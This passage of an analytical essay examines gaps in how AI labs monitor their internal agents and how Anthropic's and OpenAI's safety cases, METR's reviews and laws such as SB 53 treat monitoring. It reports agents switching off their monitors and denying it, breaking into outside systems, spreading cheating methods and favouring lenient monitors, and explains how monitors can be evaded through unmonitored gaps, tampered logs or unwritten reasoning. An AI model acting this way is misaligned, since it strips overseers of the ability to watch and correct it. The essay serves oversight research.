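| 10,000 times as high | 66 |
| An incident in every transcript | about 10,000 |

So a gap of 0.1% hardly matters unless the work in it is at least hundreds of times as dangerous as the rest. That is quite reassuring if transcripts go missing at random, for example because a logging server sometimes fails. A larger gap matters even if the work in it is much less dangerous than that. METR estimated in July that at least 6% of the traffic from agents on OpenAI's stronger models through the Responses API was not eligible for monitoring. If 6% of a lab's activity were unmonitored and its danger were 100 times the bound for the rest, the overall bound would rise from 6 to about 42.

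### Evidence that narrows the bound

A lab can narrow the bound most directly by reading some of the unmonitored work. Suppose it draws 3,000 transcripts at random from the unmonitored 0.1%, reviews them with the same detection rate of 0.5 and finds nothing serious. The rate in the gap is then at most about 1 in 500, and the overall bound falls from about 10,000 to about 26 per 10 million. Because this combines two 95% bounds, the lab can be only about 90% confident that both hold. Reviewing another 90 million transcripts from the activity it already monitors would lower the overall bound by much less.

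The lab can sample unmonitored activity only if it knows where that activity is and has kept a record of it. If an employee's script never logged anything, the lab has to sample other scripts and explain why they are similar to that one.

Limited access also narrows the bound, because an agent that can't reach anything important can do little damage even if it behaves badly. But labs can't assume that their internal agents have limited access. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that summarises METR's findings, reports that agents inside AI companies often have permissions similar to those of human employees. METR knew of no company that had strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions.

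A lab may also expect little harm from a model because the model is weak. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, OpenAI had not required misbehaviour monitoring for models at the level of GPT-6 Luna, one of its less capable models. That seems reasonable for a model working by itself, but less so when a stronger agent can start jobs that run on the weaker model, since the stronger agent may then be doing the planning. The lab therefore has to show that the whole system is weak, including whatever gives the model its instructions.

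### Gaps that are riskier than average

A gap in monitoring widens the bound when its cause also makes the activity more dangerous. The clearest example is the hacking tests of July 2026, which OpenAI ran without a misbehaviour monitor and with fewer restrictions on the agents.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that using a light test setup instead of the production setup could make agents more than 100 times as likely to compromise outside systems. A factor of 100 alone would barely change the bound for a gap of 0.1%. But the tests also rewarded hacking and included impossible tasks, which might have multiplied the risk further, so an unmonitored workload 1,000 times as risky as ordinary coding no longer seems far-fetched.

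Gaps that an agent can notice are worse, because the agent can wait for one before misbehaving. An agent that behaved well in monitored sessions and badly elsewhere would have a perfect monitoring record, and no amount of monitored data would lower the estimate of how often it misbehaves in the gap. This could happen without a secret plan, since the agent might only have learned in training that some kinds of job have stricter checks than others.

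An agent might also create a gap. CNA reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could in principle have let agents keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. These outside researchers were looking for weaknesses, and CNA does not report that any agent used this one. But where such a weakness exists, the unmonitored share is no longer a fixed number such as 0.1%, because an agent could leave it close to zero on ordinary days and then hide exactly the actions that matter for safety.

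The lab can reasonably reply that an agent usually has to create a gap in monitoring from inside a monitored session. In the October cases at OpenAI where agents launched new workloads without monitoring, the agents that launched them were still monitored. If the monitor reliably flags attempts to weaken monitoring, the lab can step in before the agent uses the gap, so it doesn't need to see everything that would have happened afterwards. The lab should therefore publish a separate detection rate for tampering and treat a confirmed case as urgent. OpenAI did not give its October cases its highest severity level, which weakens the reply in practice.

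### Exclusions that a lab discloses and exclusions that it misses

When a lab discloses what its monitoring excludes, readers can narrow its safety claim to match. OpenAI said in March that custom and local setups made up most of the coding traffic it didn't monitor. A careful reader could conclude that the safety claim didn't apply to those setups and ask what else protected them. The claim became narrower but no less credible for the agents it covered.

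An exclusion the lab doesn't know about does more damage, because the lab has claimed to cover activity it didn't. Anthropic's February risk assessment, for example, didn't consider contractor platforms whose filters had been off for months. When a lab learns of such a gap, it can easily correct the figure for those platforms. But it also has to ask why its process for listing systems, checking settings and reviewing drafts missed them, because the same process produced the rest of the assessment.

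A lab could estimate how many gaps remain undiscovered by having two groups search separately, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by comparing two rounds of trapping. Suppose the lab's staff find ten gaps and outsiders find eight, with four gaps on both lists. The outsiders found 40% of the staff's gaps, which suggests that they find about 40% of all gaps, so there are about 20 in total. The two groups have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, since both groups tend to find the easy gaps and miss the hard ones.

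If outsiders hold newly discovered gaps against a lab, a lab that searches hard and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches, and other labs will learn to keep quiet. Outsiders should therefore consider how a gap came to light as well as the fact that it existed. If the lab's routine checks find a gap within a day, that is evidence that the checks work. The process deserves less trust if the gap lasts for months or outsiders find it, even if the lab then fixes it quickly.

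### Safeguards that fail together

A lab can also defend unmonitored activity by citing its other safeguards. OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, with model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers. This is sensible engineering, but it can lead to an arithmetic mistake.

Suppose a sandbox lets through one escape attempt in 100 and a monitor misses one escape in 20. Multiplying the two gives a chance of 1 in 2,000 that an attempt both succeeds and goes unnoticed. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is just as likely to work when the sandbox has failed as at any other time. The correct calculation is:

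chance that both fail = chance that the sandbox fails × chance that the monitor fails, given that the sandbox has failed

If half of the successful escapes also give the agent enough control to disable the monitor, the monitor fails in all of those and in one in 20 of the rest. The chance that both safeguards fail is then 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 1 in 190, more than ten times the product of the two failure rates. Without evidence about how the two failures are related, the lab can claim only the failure rate of the better safeguard, here 1 in 100.

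This kind of shared failure is realistic. Diario TI reports that the agents in the July attack later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An agent with such access might be able to change any safeguard on the same machines, including the logs a monitor reads. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had affected the logs its monitors would have used, but a safety case shouldn't depend on an agent leaving the logs alone.

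Safeguards can also fail together without an attack. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single flag turned off both the filter meant to block dangerous answers and the log meant to record them. In OpenAI's hacking tests, several other protections were off because the sandbox was trusted, so a safety case that listed them all would have counted protections that weren't active. A more capable model may weaken two safeguards at once because it is better at both escaping a sandbox and keeping its plans out of its chain of thought.

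Labs can make safeguards less dependent on each other by keeping logs on systems that agents can't reach, giving different teams control over containment and monitoring, and using network alarms that work however persuasive an agent's reasoning is. Dependence can even help, because an escape often causes unusual network traffic, which makes it easier to notice than ordinary misbehaviour. A lab that wants credit for this should test it by breaking the sandbox in an exercise and measuring how often the monitor still raises an alert.

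### Does partial monitoring deter a model?

Unmonitored activity would be less worrying if the chance of being monitored kept agents honest, as it often does with people. A tax authority audits few returns, but the possibility of an audit discourages many people from cheating. *Truthgate* cites research in which even an image of watching eyes changed how people behaved.

Consider an agent that weighs its options coldly. Let g be what it gains from misbehaving undetected and L what it loses if the lab catches it. With a sampling rate of s and a detection rate of d, misbehaviour is a bad bet only if:

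s × d × L > (1 − s × d) × g

At a sampling rate of 25% and a detection rate of 80%, the loss has to be more than four times the gain to deter an agent. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, it has to be more than about 620 times the gain. Light sampling can therefore deter only an agent that stands to lose far more than it could gain.

It isn't clear what an agent loses by being caught. A person may lose a job and will remember it. An agent typically starts its next task without remembering the last one, and labs try not to let monitors' flags affect rewards in training. But if a model has long-term aims, being caught once could end its chance to pursue them, because the lab could retrain or withdraw every copy. If deterrence works at all, it may work best on a model that schemes patiently and worst on an agent focused only on finishing its task. Labs mostly report misbehaviour of the second kind.

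There is little direct evidence that monitoring deters agents, and what exists is not very encouraging. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers warned agents that their behaviour, their thoughts or both would be monitored. The warnings generally made collusion only marginally less severe. When the prompt encouraged collusion only implicitly, warning agents that their thoughts would be monitored significantly increased collusion. The agents were making market decisions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to coding agents in a lab.

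Models seem to respond to differences between monitors by favouring lenient ones. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers let models choose who would monitor them. When the instructions required monitoring or gave the models an incentive to use it, most models systematically chose the most lenient monitor available. When monitoring was optional, they switched it on too rarely for the researchers to analyse their choices properly. Models that were less disposed to accept monitoring also disabled it more often.

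This suggests that monitoring might move misbehaviour instead of preventing it. *Truthgate* tests for this by telling a coding agent, in a single sentence, that its work will be watched, then measuring what happens and whether any cheating moves to a channel described as unwatched. If monitoring covers only some channels and cheating moves to the others, the monitored record improves while the overall risk stays the same, and the lab becomes more confident without good reason.

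OpenAI's October cases also give little support to the claim that monitoring deters agents. Help Net Security reports that both agents stopped to consider whether the monitor should stay on, then convinced themselves to switch it off. Knowing about the monitor didn't restrain them, although a case where an agent considered this and left the monitor on would be much less likely to make the news.

For now, a safety case shouldn't count deterrence as a safeguard for unmonitored activity. Labs should still make their sampling unpredictable, because this leaves an agent no obvious place to misbehave undetected and takes little more effort than a fixed schedule. They can also measure deterrence by telling agents different things about monitoring while secretly monitoring all of them.

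### When the model or the workload changes

Each of the other premises can stop being true within a few months. OpenAI accepts that evidence justifying confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A test environment that seemed realistic to an older model may look artificial to a newer one. Workloads also change, so an agent that only edited code in spring might be launching training runs by autumn.

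A new model also has no record of its own. Suppose a lab reviews 2 million transcripts a month with a monitor whose detection rate is 0.5. After five clean months, the bound for the model is 6 in 10 million. If the lab replaces the model, the bound for the new one after one clean month is 30 in 10 million. The lab can use the old record only if it can show that the two models behave similarly and that the monitor detects the new model's misbehaviour equally well.

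Constant fixes may not solve this problem. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a developer that keeps patching the latest issue is sitting on a time bomb. A lab can fix only the failures it notices, so after many rounds of fixes, the remaining failures could be mostly ones its monitors can't detect, even as its measured results keep improving. This concern is partly answered by the fact that many fixes are general. For example, cutting a training cluster off from the internet protects against escapes that nobody has thought of yet.

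A lab can also slow down until its evidence has caught up. OpenAI used its two-week training pause in August 2026 partly to extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer and used smaller-scale training to check its safeguards. Engadget quotes the company as saying that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This is a significant admission about the premise that everything stays true, because OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to move fast.

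Pauses are easier to justify if the safety case states in advance when it expires. It could expire when a new model exceeds a set level of capability, when a workload gains new permissions, or when coverage falls below a stated minimum. Otherwise the lab has to decide, when it most wants to release something, whether its old evidence still applies.

### From a low rate to an acceptable risk

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion needs a threshold for acceptable risk. For a lab that produces 2 million transcripts a month, a bound of 6 in 10 million would still allow about 14 serious incidents a year. That might be acceptable if each one meant a few deleted files, but it would not be if one of them could shut down a hospital.

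In Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety case, the yearly chance of an event that causes 1,000 or more deaths had to be below one in ten million. A clean monitoring record can't support a claim that strong by itself, because no lab could collect enough transcripts. To get from 14 possible incidents to a figure that low, the lab would need to show that hardly any of them could turn into a disaster. Most of the evidence would have to be about what its agents can reach and how reliably people can stop them.

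## How published safety cases use monitoring, and what reviewers concluded

Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments about the harm its own agents might do. Between October 2025 and August 2026, it argued four times that its models were unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Monitoring supports all four arguments, but the later ones depend on it more because the models had become too capable for Anthropic to rely as heavily on their weaknesses.

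### The 2025 pilot on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first argument as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risk from its models. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

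Anthropic (2025) assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a model's misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk as very low but not completely negligible, and made three main claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks, even when told to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions.

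Two of these claims concern limited capability and one concerns observed alignment. None is about monitoring, although Anthropic listed its "incomplete but nontrivial" monitoring and security measures among the supports for its conclusion and warned that weakening any one support could increase the risk substantially. At this stage, monitoring served mainly to catch a model that was not skilled enough to hide sabotage. If a model's attempts at complicated sabotage usually fail visibly, even monitoring with gaps should eventually reveal that the model tends to make them.

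Anthropic tested this clumsiness in two evaluations. In SHADE-Arena, a model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without being caught. With extended thinking on, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task. The other evaluation measured whether a model could commit sabotage rarely enough to get past spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real intermittent monitoring, but was "somewhat competent" when there was an obvious and foreseeable difference between monitored and unmonitored work.

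That exception matters for coverage because a lab that monitors one coding tool and not another creates the kind of difference that Opus 4 could exploit. Many of the gaps found in 2026 were differences of this kind. Anthropic also had little confidence that these evaluations had brought out the model's full ability, so its real ability may have been greater.

Anthropic conceded that its evidence gave less reassurance about one-off actions than about long schemes. It was least able to rule out a model trying to damage the company by leaking its proprietary information, though it considered this the danger furthest removed from a catastrophe. A leak may take only one step, so a monitor that samples transcripts or reads them late offers little protection against it. Bowman later said that models of that time could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. The monitors were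 evidently more important than their absence from the three main claims suggests.

### A more definite job for the monitors in February 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 still rated the risk "very low but not negligible", but it gave monitoring a clearer purpose. It distinguished two kinds of misalignment. A model with coherent misaligned goals would pursue them consistently across many situations and try to hide them. A model with context-dependent misalignment would pursue a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, so it might behave well in every test and then misbehave when a job involved, say, an unusual combination of tools.

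Anthropic was fairly confident that it had ruled out coherent misaligned goals. It called its case against context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker, because that case depended on which scenarios it had tested, and it relied on its safeguards to manage the remaining risk. The safeguards therefore had to work in situations the testers hadn't thought of. The automatic offline monitoring that Anthropic listed covered employees' use of Claude Code, but an unforeseen situation could easily arise elsewhere.

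Anthropic's safety argument relied on the model's limited capabilities as well as on monitoring. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down or to carry out complex long-term plans, and that together these limits made it very difficult for the model to do ambitious harm with the safeguards in place. But in a passage quoted in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic also reported that, when told to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, Opus 4.6 did so significantly better than earlier models. The company found this concerning but did not think it undermined its other conclusions.

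Anthropic also took reassurance from Opus 4.6's similarity to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without finding serious warning signs. Anthropic added that this argument could not show that all its future models would be safe, since it works only when a new model closely resembles one that people have already used and studied.

### Two pillars for Claude Mythos Preview

The argument from a similar predecessor was much weaker two months later, because Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 by more than any previous release had improved on the one before. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore gave the argument less weight. Anthropic also could not rely on limited access, because Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was considering.

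Anthropic now divided its case into two pillars. It assessed how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action, and separately how likely an attempt was to succeed despite the company's monitoring and security. The structure amounts to:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds despite the safeguards

If the chance of an attempt is 1 in 1,000 and the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the risk is 1 in 10,000. But if the safeguards rely entirely on monitoring and half of all attempts would happen where no monitor is running, they stop only 45%, and the risk rises to 5.5 in 10,000. These figures are invented to illustrate how a coverage gap now directly affected the conclusion.

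The two pillars could also fail together, because a model that was good at hiding its aims could both look well aligned in tests and get past the monitors. Anthropic considered evidence about covert abilities in both assessments, so the monitoring argument still depended partly on limits to the model's abilities.

Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It disclosed finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It did not consider them a significant danger at this level of capability, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring, among other things.

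Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of one test to say that red-teamers had attacked one key component of the system that monitored reinforcement learning, not the full system. The distinction matters in a safety case because a strong component does not help with activity that never reaches it.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* identifies another weakness in the argument. Anthropic discussed the possibility that misalignment might spread from one agent to others while Mythos Preview was in use, and Redwood largely agreed with its analysis. But Redwood found that the later parts of the argument, including the overall assessment, did not mention this possibility. Three months later, OpenAI's agents spread a cheating method through a shared message board. An estimate that treats each agent's behaviour as independent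 would understate the risk of such spread.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August argument was more formal. According to thezvi, it sorted misalignment into three groups: forms the company knew about, unknown severe forms that would appear across many situations, and unknown severe forms that would appear only in particular contexts. For each group it considered three quantities, which can be written as:

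risk = p₁h₁m₁ + p₂h₂m₂ + p₃h₃m₃

Each p is the probability that the misalignment exists, each h is the expected harm if it does, and each m is the fraction of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Monitoring affects the result mainly through the m's.

Anthropic argued that known forms of misalignment would cause little harm and that unknown, widespread forms were very unlikely to exist. It was less confident about context-dependent forms. It thought its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but it was only somewhat confident that they would prevent one from unknown, widespread misalignment. thezvi rejects even this modest claim, because such misalignment would already have escaped notice, which is a reason to doubt that the same safeguards would stop it. His point is strong, and it also suggests that m₂ should be higher in the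 case where h₂ matters.

All of this depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, the company acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Much of the argument in August therefore still depended on the models' limited capability, and so did the monitoring.

These claims alone supported a rating of very low risk. But Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, wrote that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low", because its uncertainty had increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited its recent cybersecurity incidents. So Anthropic had become less sure that its reasoning was reliable, but had not found a new way for its models to cause a catastrophe. Its reduced confidence seems right after agents attacked real companies in tests that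 staff believed were isolated.

The size of the change is unclear. In the pilot, Anthropic said it could not reach a consensus on a precise probability, and it has kept to verbal ratings. A reader can tell that "low" means more risk than "very low", but not whether it means twice as much or fifty times as much.

The August argument also covered eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or running unauthorised copies of itself. thezvi objects that ruling out a list of dangers the company has prepared for is little evidence against dangers it has not thought of. The incidents behind the new rating support his objection, since none of the eight routes involves an agent breaking into an unrelated company during a routine test. Anthropic defended the shorter list it used for Mythos Preview by saying that those routes were representative enough of the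 risks it meant to cover.

Anthropic disclosed very low sampling rates for some traffic and a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. The assessment also included Model 2, an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release. Internal monitoring is especially important for such a model because customers will never be able to discover its faults.

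### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these arguments with access to non-public material, but its list of publications includes no review of the Mythos Preview assessment.

| Anthropic's argument | Anthropic's rating | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on Opus 4, October 2025 | Very low, not completely negligible | Agreed that the risk was low |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found weaknesses in the reasoning |
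| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | The evidence did not adequately support the conclusion |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models | No review listed |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low | Affirmed that the risk was low, but questioned the methodology |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) said that Anthropic might be overconfident about the reliability of monitoring. Anthropic had shown that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR doubted that this applied to simple thoughts, such as recognising a test or acting on a misaligned aim. A model might do significant "instinctual" reasoning of this sort without writing it down, so a monitor reading the chain of thought would miss it. METR still considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.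 Anthropic also relied on limited capability to make up for a possible weakness in monitoring.

METR was more critical of the evidence for Opus 4.6. It was "uncertain" whether Anthropic had shown that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment. It agreed that the model's limited capabilities made ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring, but found significant problems with Anthropic's argument that the model had those limits. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR did not trust to catch new capabilities. Anthropic also made few predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and it tested the model's ability to conceal things without first training the model to do so as well as possible.

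The review also addresses the worry that a monitor might protect a copy of itself. Anthropic had run small trials to see whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook another copy's bad behaviour, as a misaligned model might, and had found nothing concerning. METR expected models to recognise such scenarios as artificial, which would make the reassuring results less informative. METR added that it would have been less confident in its overall verdict if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence is not available for a model used only inside the company.

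In METR's most direct test of Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher acted in place of an AI model inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, METR (2026) reports. Yet METR concluded that current models would find this very hard. A current model has to do much of its planning in text that a monitor can read, and monitors reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately.

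That conclusion is reassuring about current models but worrying about later ones. The researcher had an advantage because they could plan where the monitors couldn't see, and a model that could do the same would be in a similar position. Monitoring that works only because the agent writes down its plans is still useful, but a lab that relies on it should measure how much the agent can do without writing them down, and reconsider its safety case if that ability improves.

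METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the February assessment did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating research. This criticism did not concern monitoring, but it shows that METR was willing to reject an argument, which makes its agreement elsewhere more credible.

METR published its review of the August misalignment argument on 20 October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Since METR had also found that human review was running days behind, the low rating can't rest mainly on people stopping an agent in time. For harm that takes less than a few days, the rating has to rest on safeguards that block actions, limits to what the models can do, or evidence that they are unlikely to attempt it.

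Limits on capability may not last long. In 2025, Opus 4 could not keep from mentioning its side task. Less than a year later, Opus 4.6 was markedly better at working unnoticed. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that pace, AI systems would advance as much during a six-month effort to improve monitoring as they used to in a full year.

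### OpenAI's safety cases for each workload

OpenAI is instead organising its monitoring safety cases so that each category of workload has its own. Its September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers training as well as release, which partly answers safety engineers' objection that AI companies think about safety cases too late.

Anthropic starts from ways a model could cause a catastrophe and asks what would prevent each one. This focuses attention on the worst outcomes, but it can lead the company to overlook an entire workload, as happened with its contractor platforms. Starting from workloads makes such an omission easier to notice, but it may leave nobody responsible for harm that crosses from one workload to another.

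A lab could combine the approaches by checking every route to harm against every workload. Eight routes and twelve workloads would give 96 combinations. Staff could dismiss most of them in a sentence. For example, an agent that edits documentation has no plausible way to copy a model's weights. Monitoring would have to work for the combinations that staff could not dismiss quickly.

OpenAI's approach also controls research more directly. If Control Room works as described, a research job that uses agents can't get output from the model without an approved safety case, whereas Anthropic's assessments mostly describe systems that are already running. But if a safety case stays inside the company, only the people who approve it can be reassured by it. They may be under pressure to let the research go ahead, and outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

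Other companies' public assessments vary. Redwood Research credits Meta with combining its evidence about its Muse Spark model into an overall assessment of loss-of-control risk, and considers this notably better than what xAI published for Grok 4.1 or OpenAI for GPT-5.5. It adds that OpenAI did provide substantially more relevant evidence, including about monitoring. Evidence about monitors is more useful when a company also explains what it concludes from it.

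Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough for outsiders to calculate how likely its monitoring is to stop a harmful act. Anthropic does not report how many flagged attacks pass its later filters, as GovAI pointed out, and OpenAI's October account left out detection rates.

### Redaction and access for outsiders

Companies can reasonably object that publishing details about their monitors could help a future model or a human attacker avoid them. The usual answer is to redact the public version and let an outside reviewer see the original.

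So far, however, this worry accounts for few of Anthropic's redactions in these arguments. Of the five redactions METR found in the Opus 4.6 assessment, four protected commercially sensitive information and one was for public safety. METR thought all five were reasonable, although Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. The redactions in the pilot concerned training data, training methods, differences between models and the state of internal research. The pilot's appendices even included the prompts for classifiers that looked for deception in the model's reasoning.

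Counting redactions can be misleading, because a company can also leave out information, such as a coverage figure, without marking the omission. METR learned things in private correspondence about Opus 4.6 that Anthropic did not include in its assessment, and METR did not review whether each omission was justified.

Giving reviewers access has nevertheless improved the arguments. For the pilot, METR received the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees. It also asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic later answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about Opus 4.6. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 assessment and expected the public text to be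 revised to resemble the later one.

Anthropic still decides which of the information it shares can be made public. METR asked it to complete a checklist confirming assumptions important to the pilot's argument, but could not publish the answers. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies in METR's study of internal agents had similar control over disclosure, and METR wrote each one a private report.

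Redaction was a bigger problem in METR's November 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. In a statement reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

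Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason to keep research methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the share of internal agents that a monitor reads, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from that figure about how to train a better model.

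An outside reviewer such as METR could confirm some facts about monitoring without explaining how the monitors work. For each workload, it could publish the coverage, the detection rate for broad types of harm and the usual delay before a person responds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, has the authority to request an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi noted in August that it had not done so. The trust could use that authority to ask for these figures without waiting for the company to offer them.

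### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send summaries of any assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The law allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as those reasons permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

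SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents, normally within 15 days. One type is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's October case, in which an agent removed a monitor and then denied it, may count as this kind of deception. The company could argue that the case did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

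The law requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't require an independent audit, so much depends on what a company puts in its own framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for creating a separate compliance framework that he says contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

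The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For a model that may pose systemic risk, a signatory agrees to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable. The report must also describe how the company uses the model, including to develop or oversee other models. Signatories must involve independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

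The code gives monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. But neither the code nor SB 53 specifically requires a developer to report what share of its internal agents' activity its monitors review, how often they detect misbehaviour, or which workloads they leave out.
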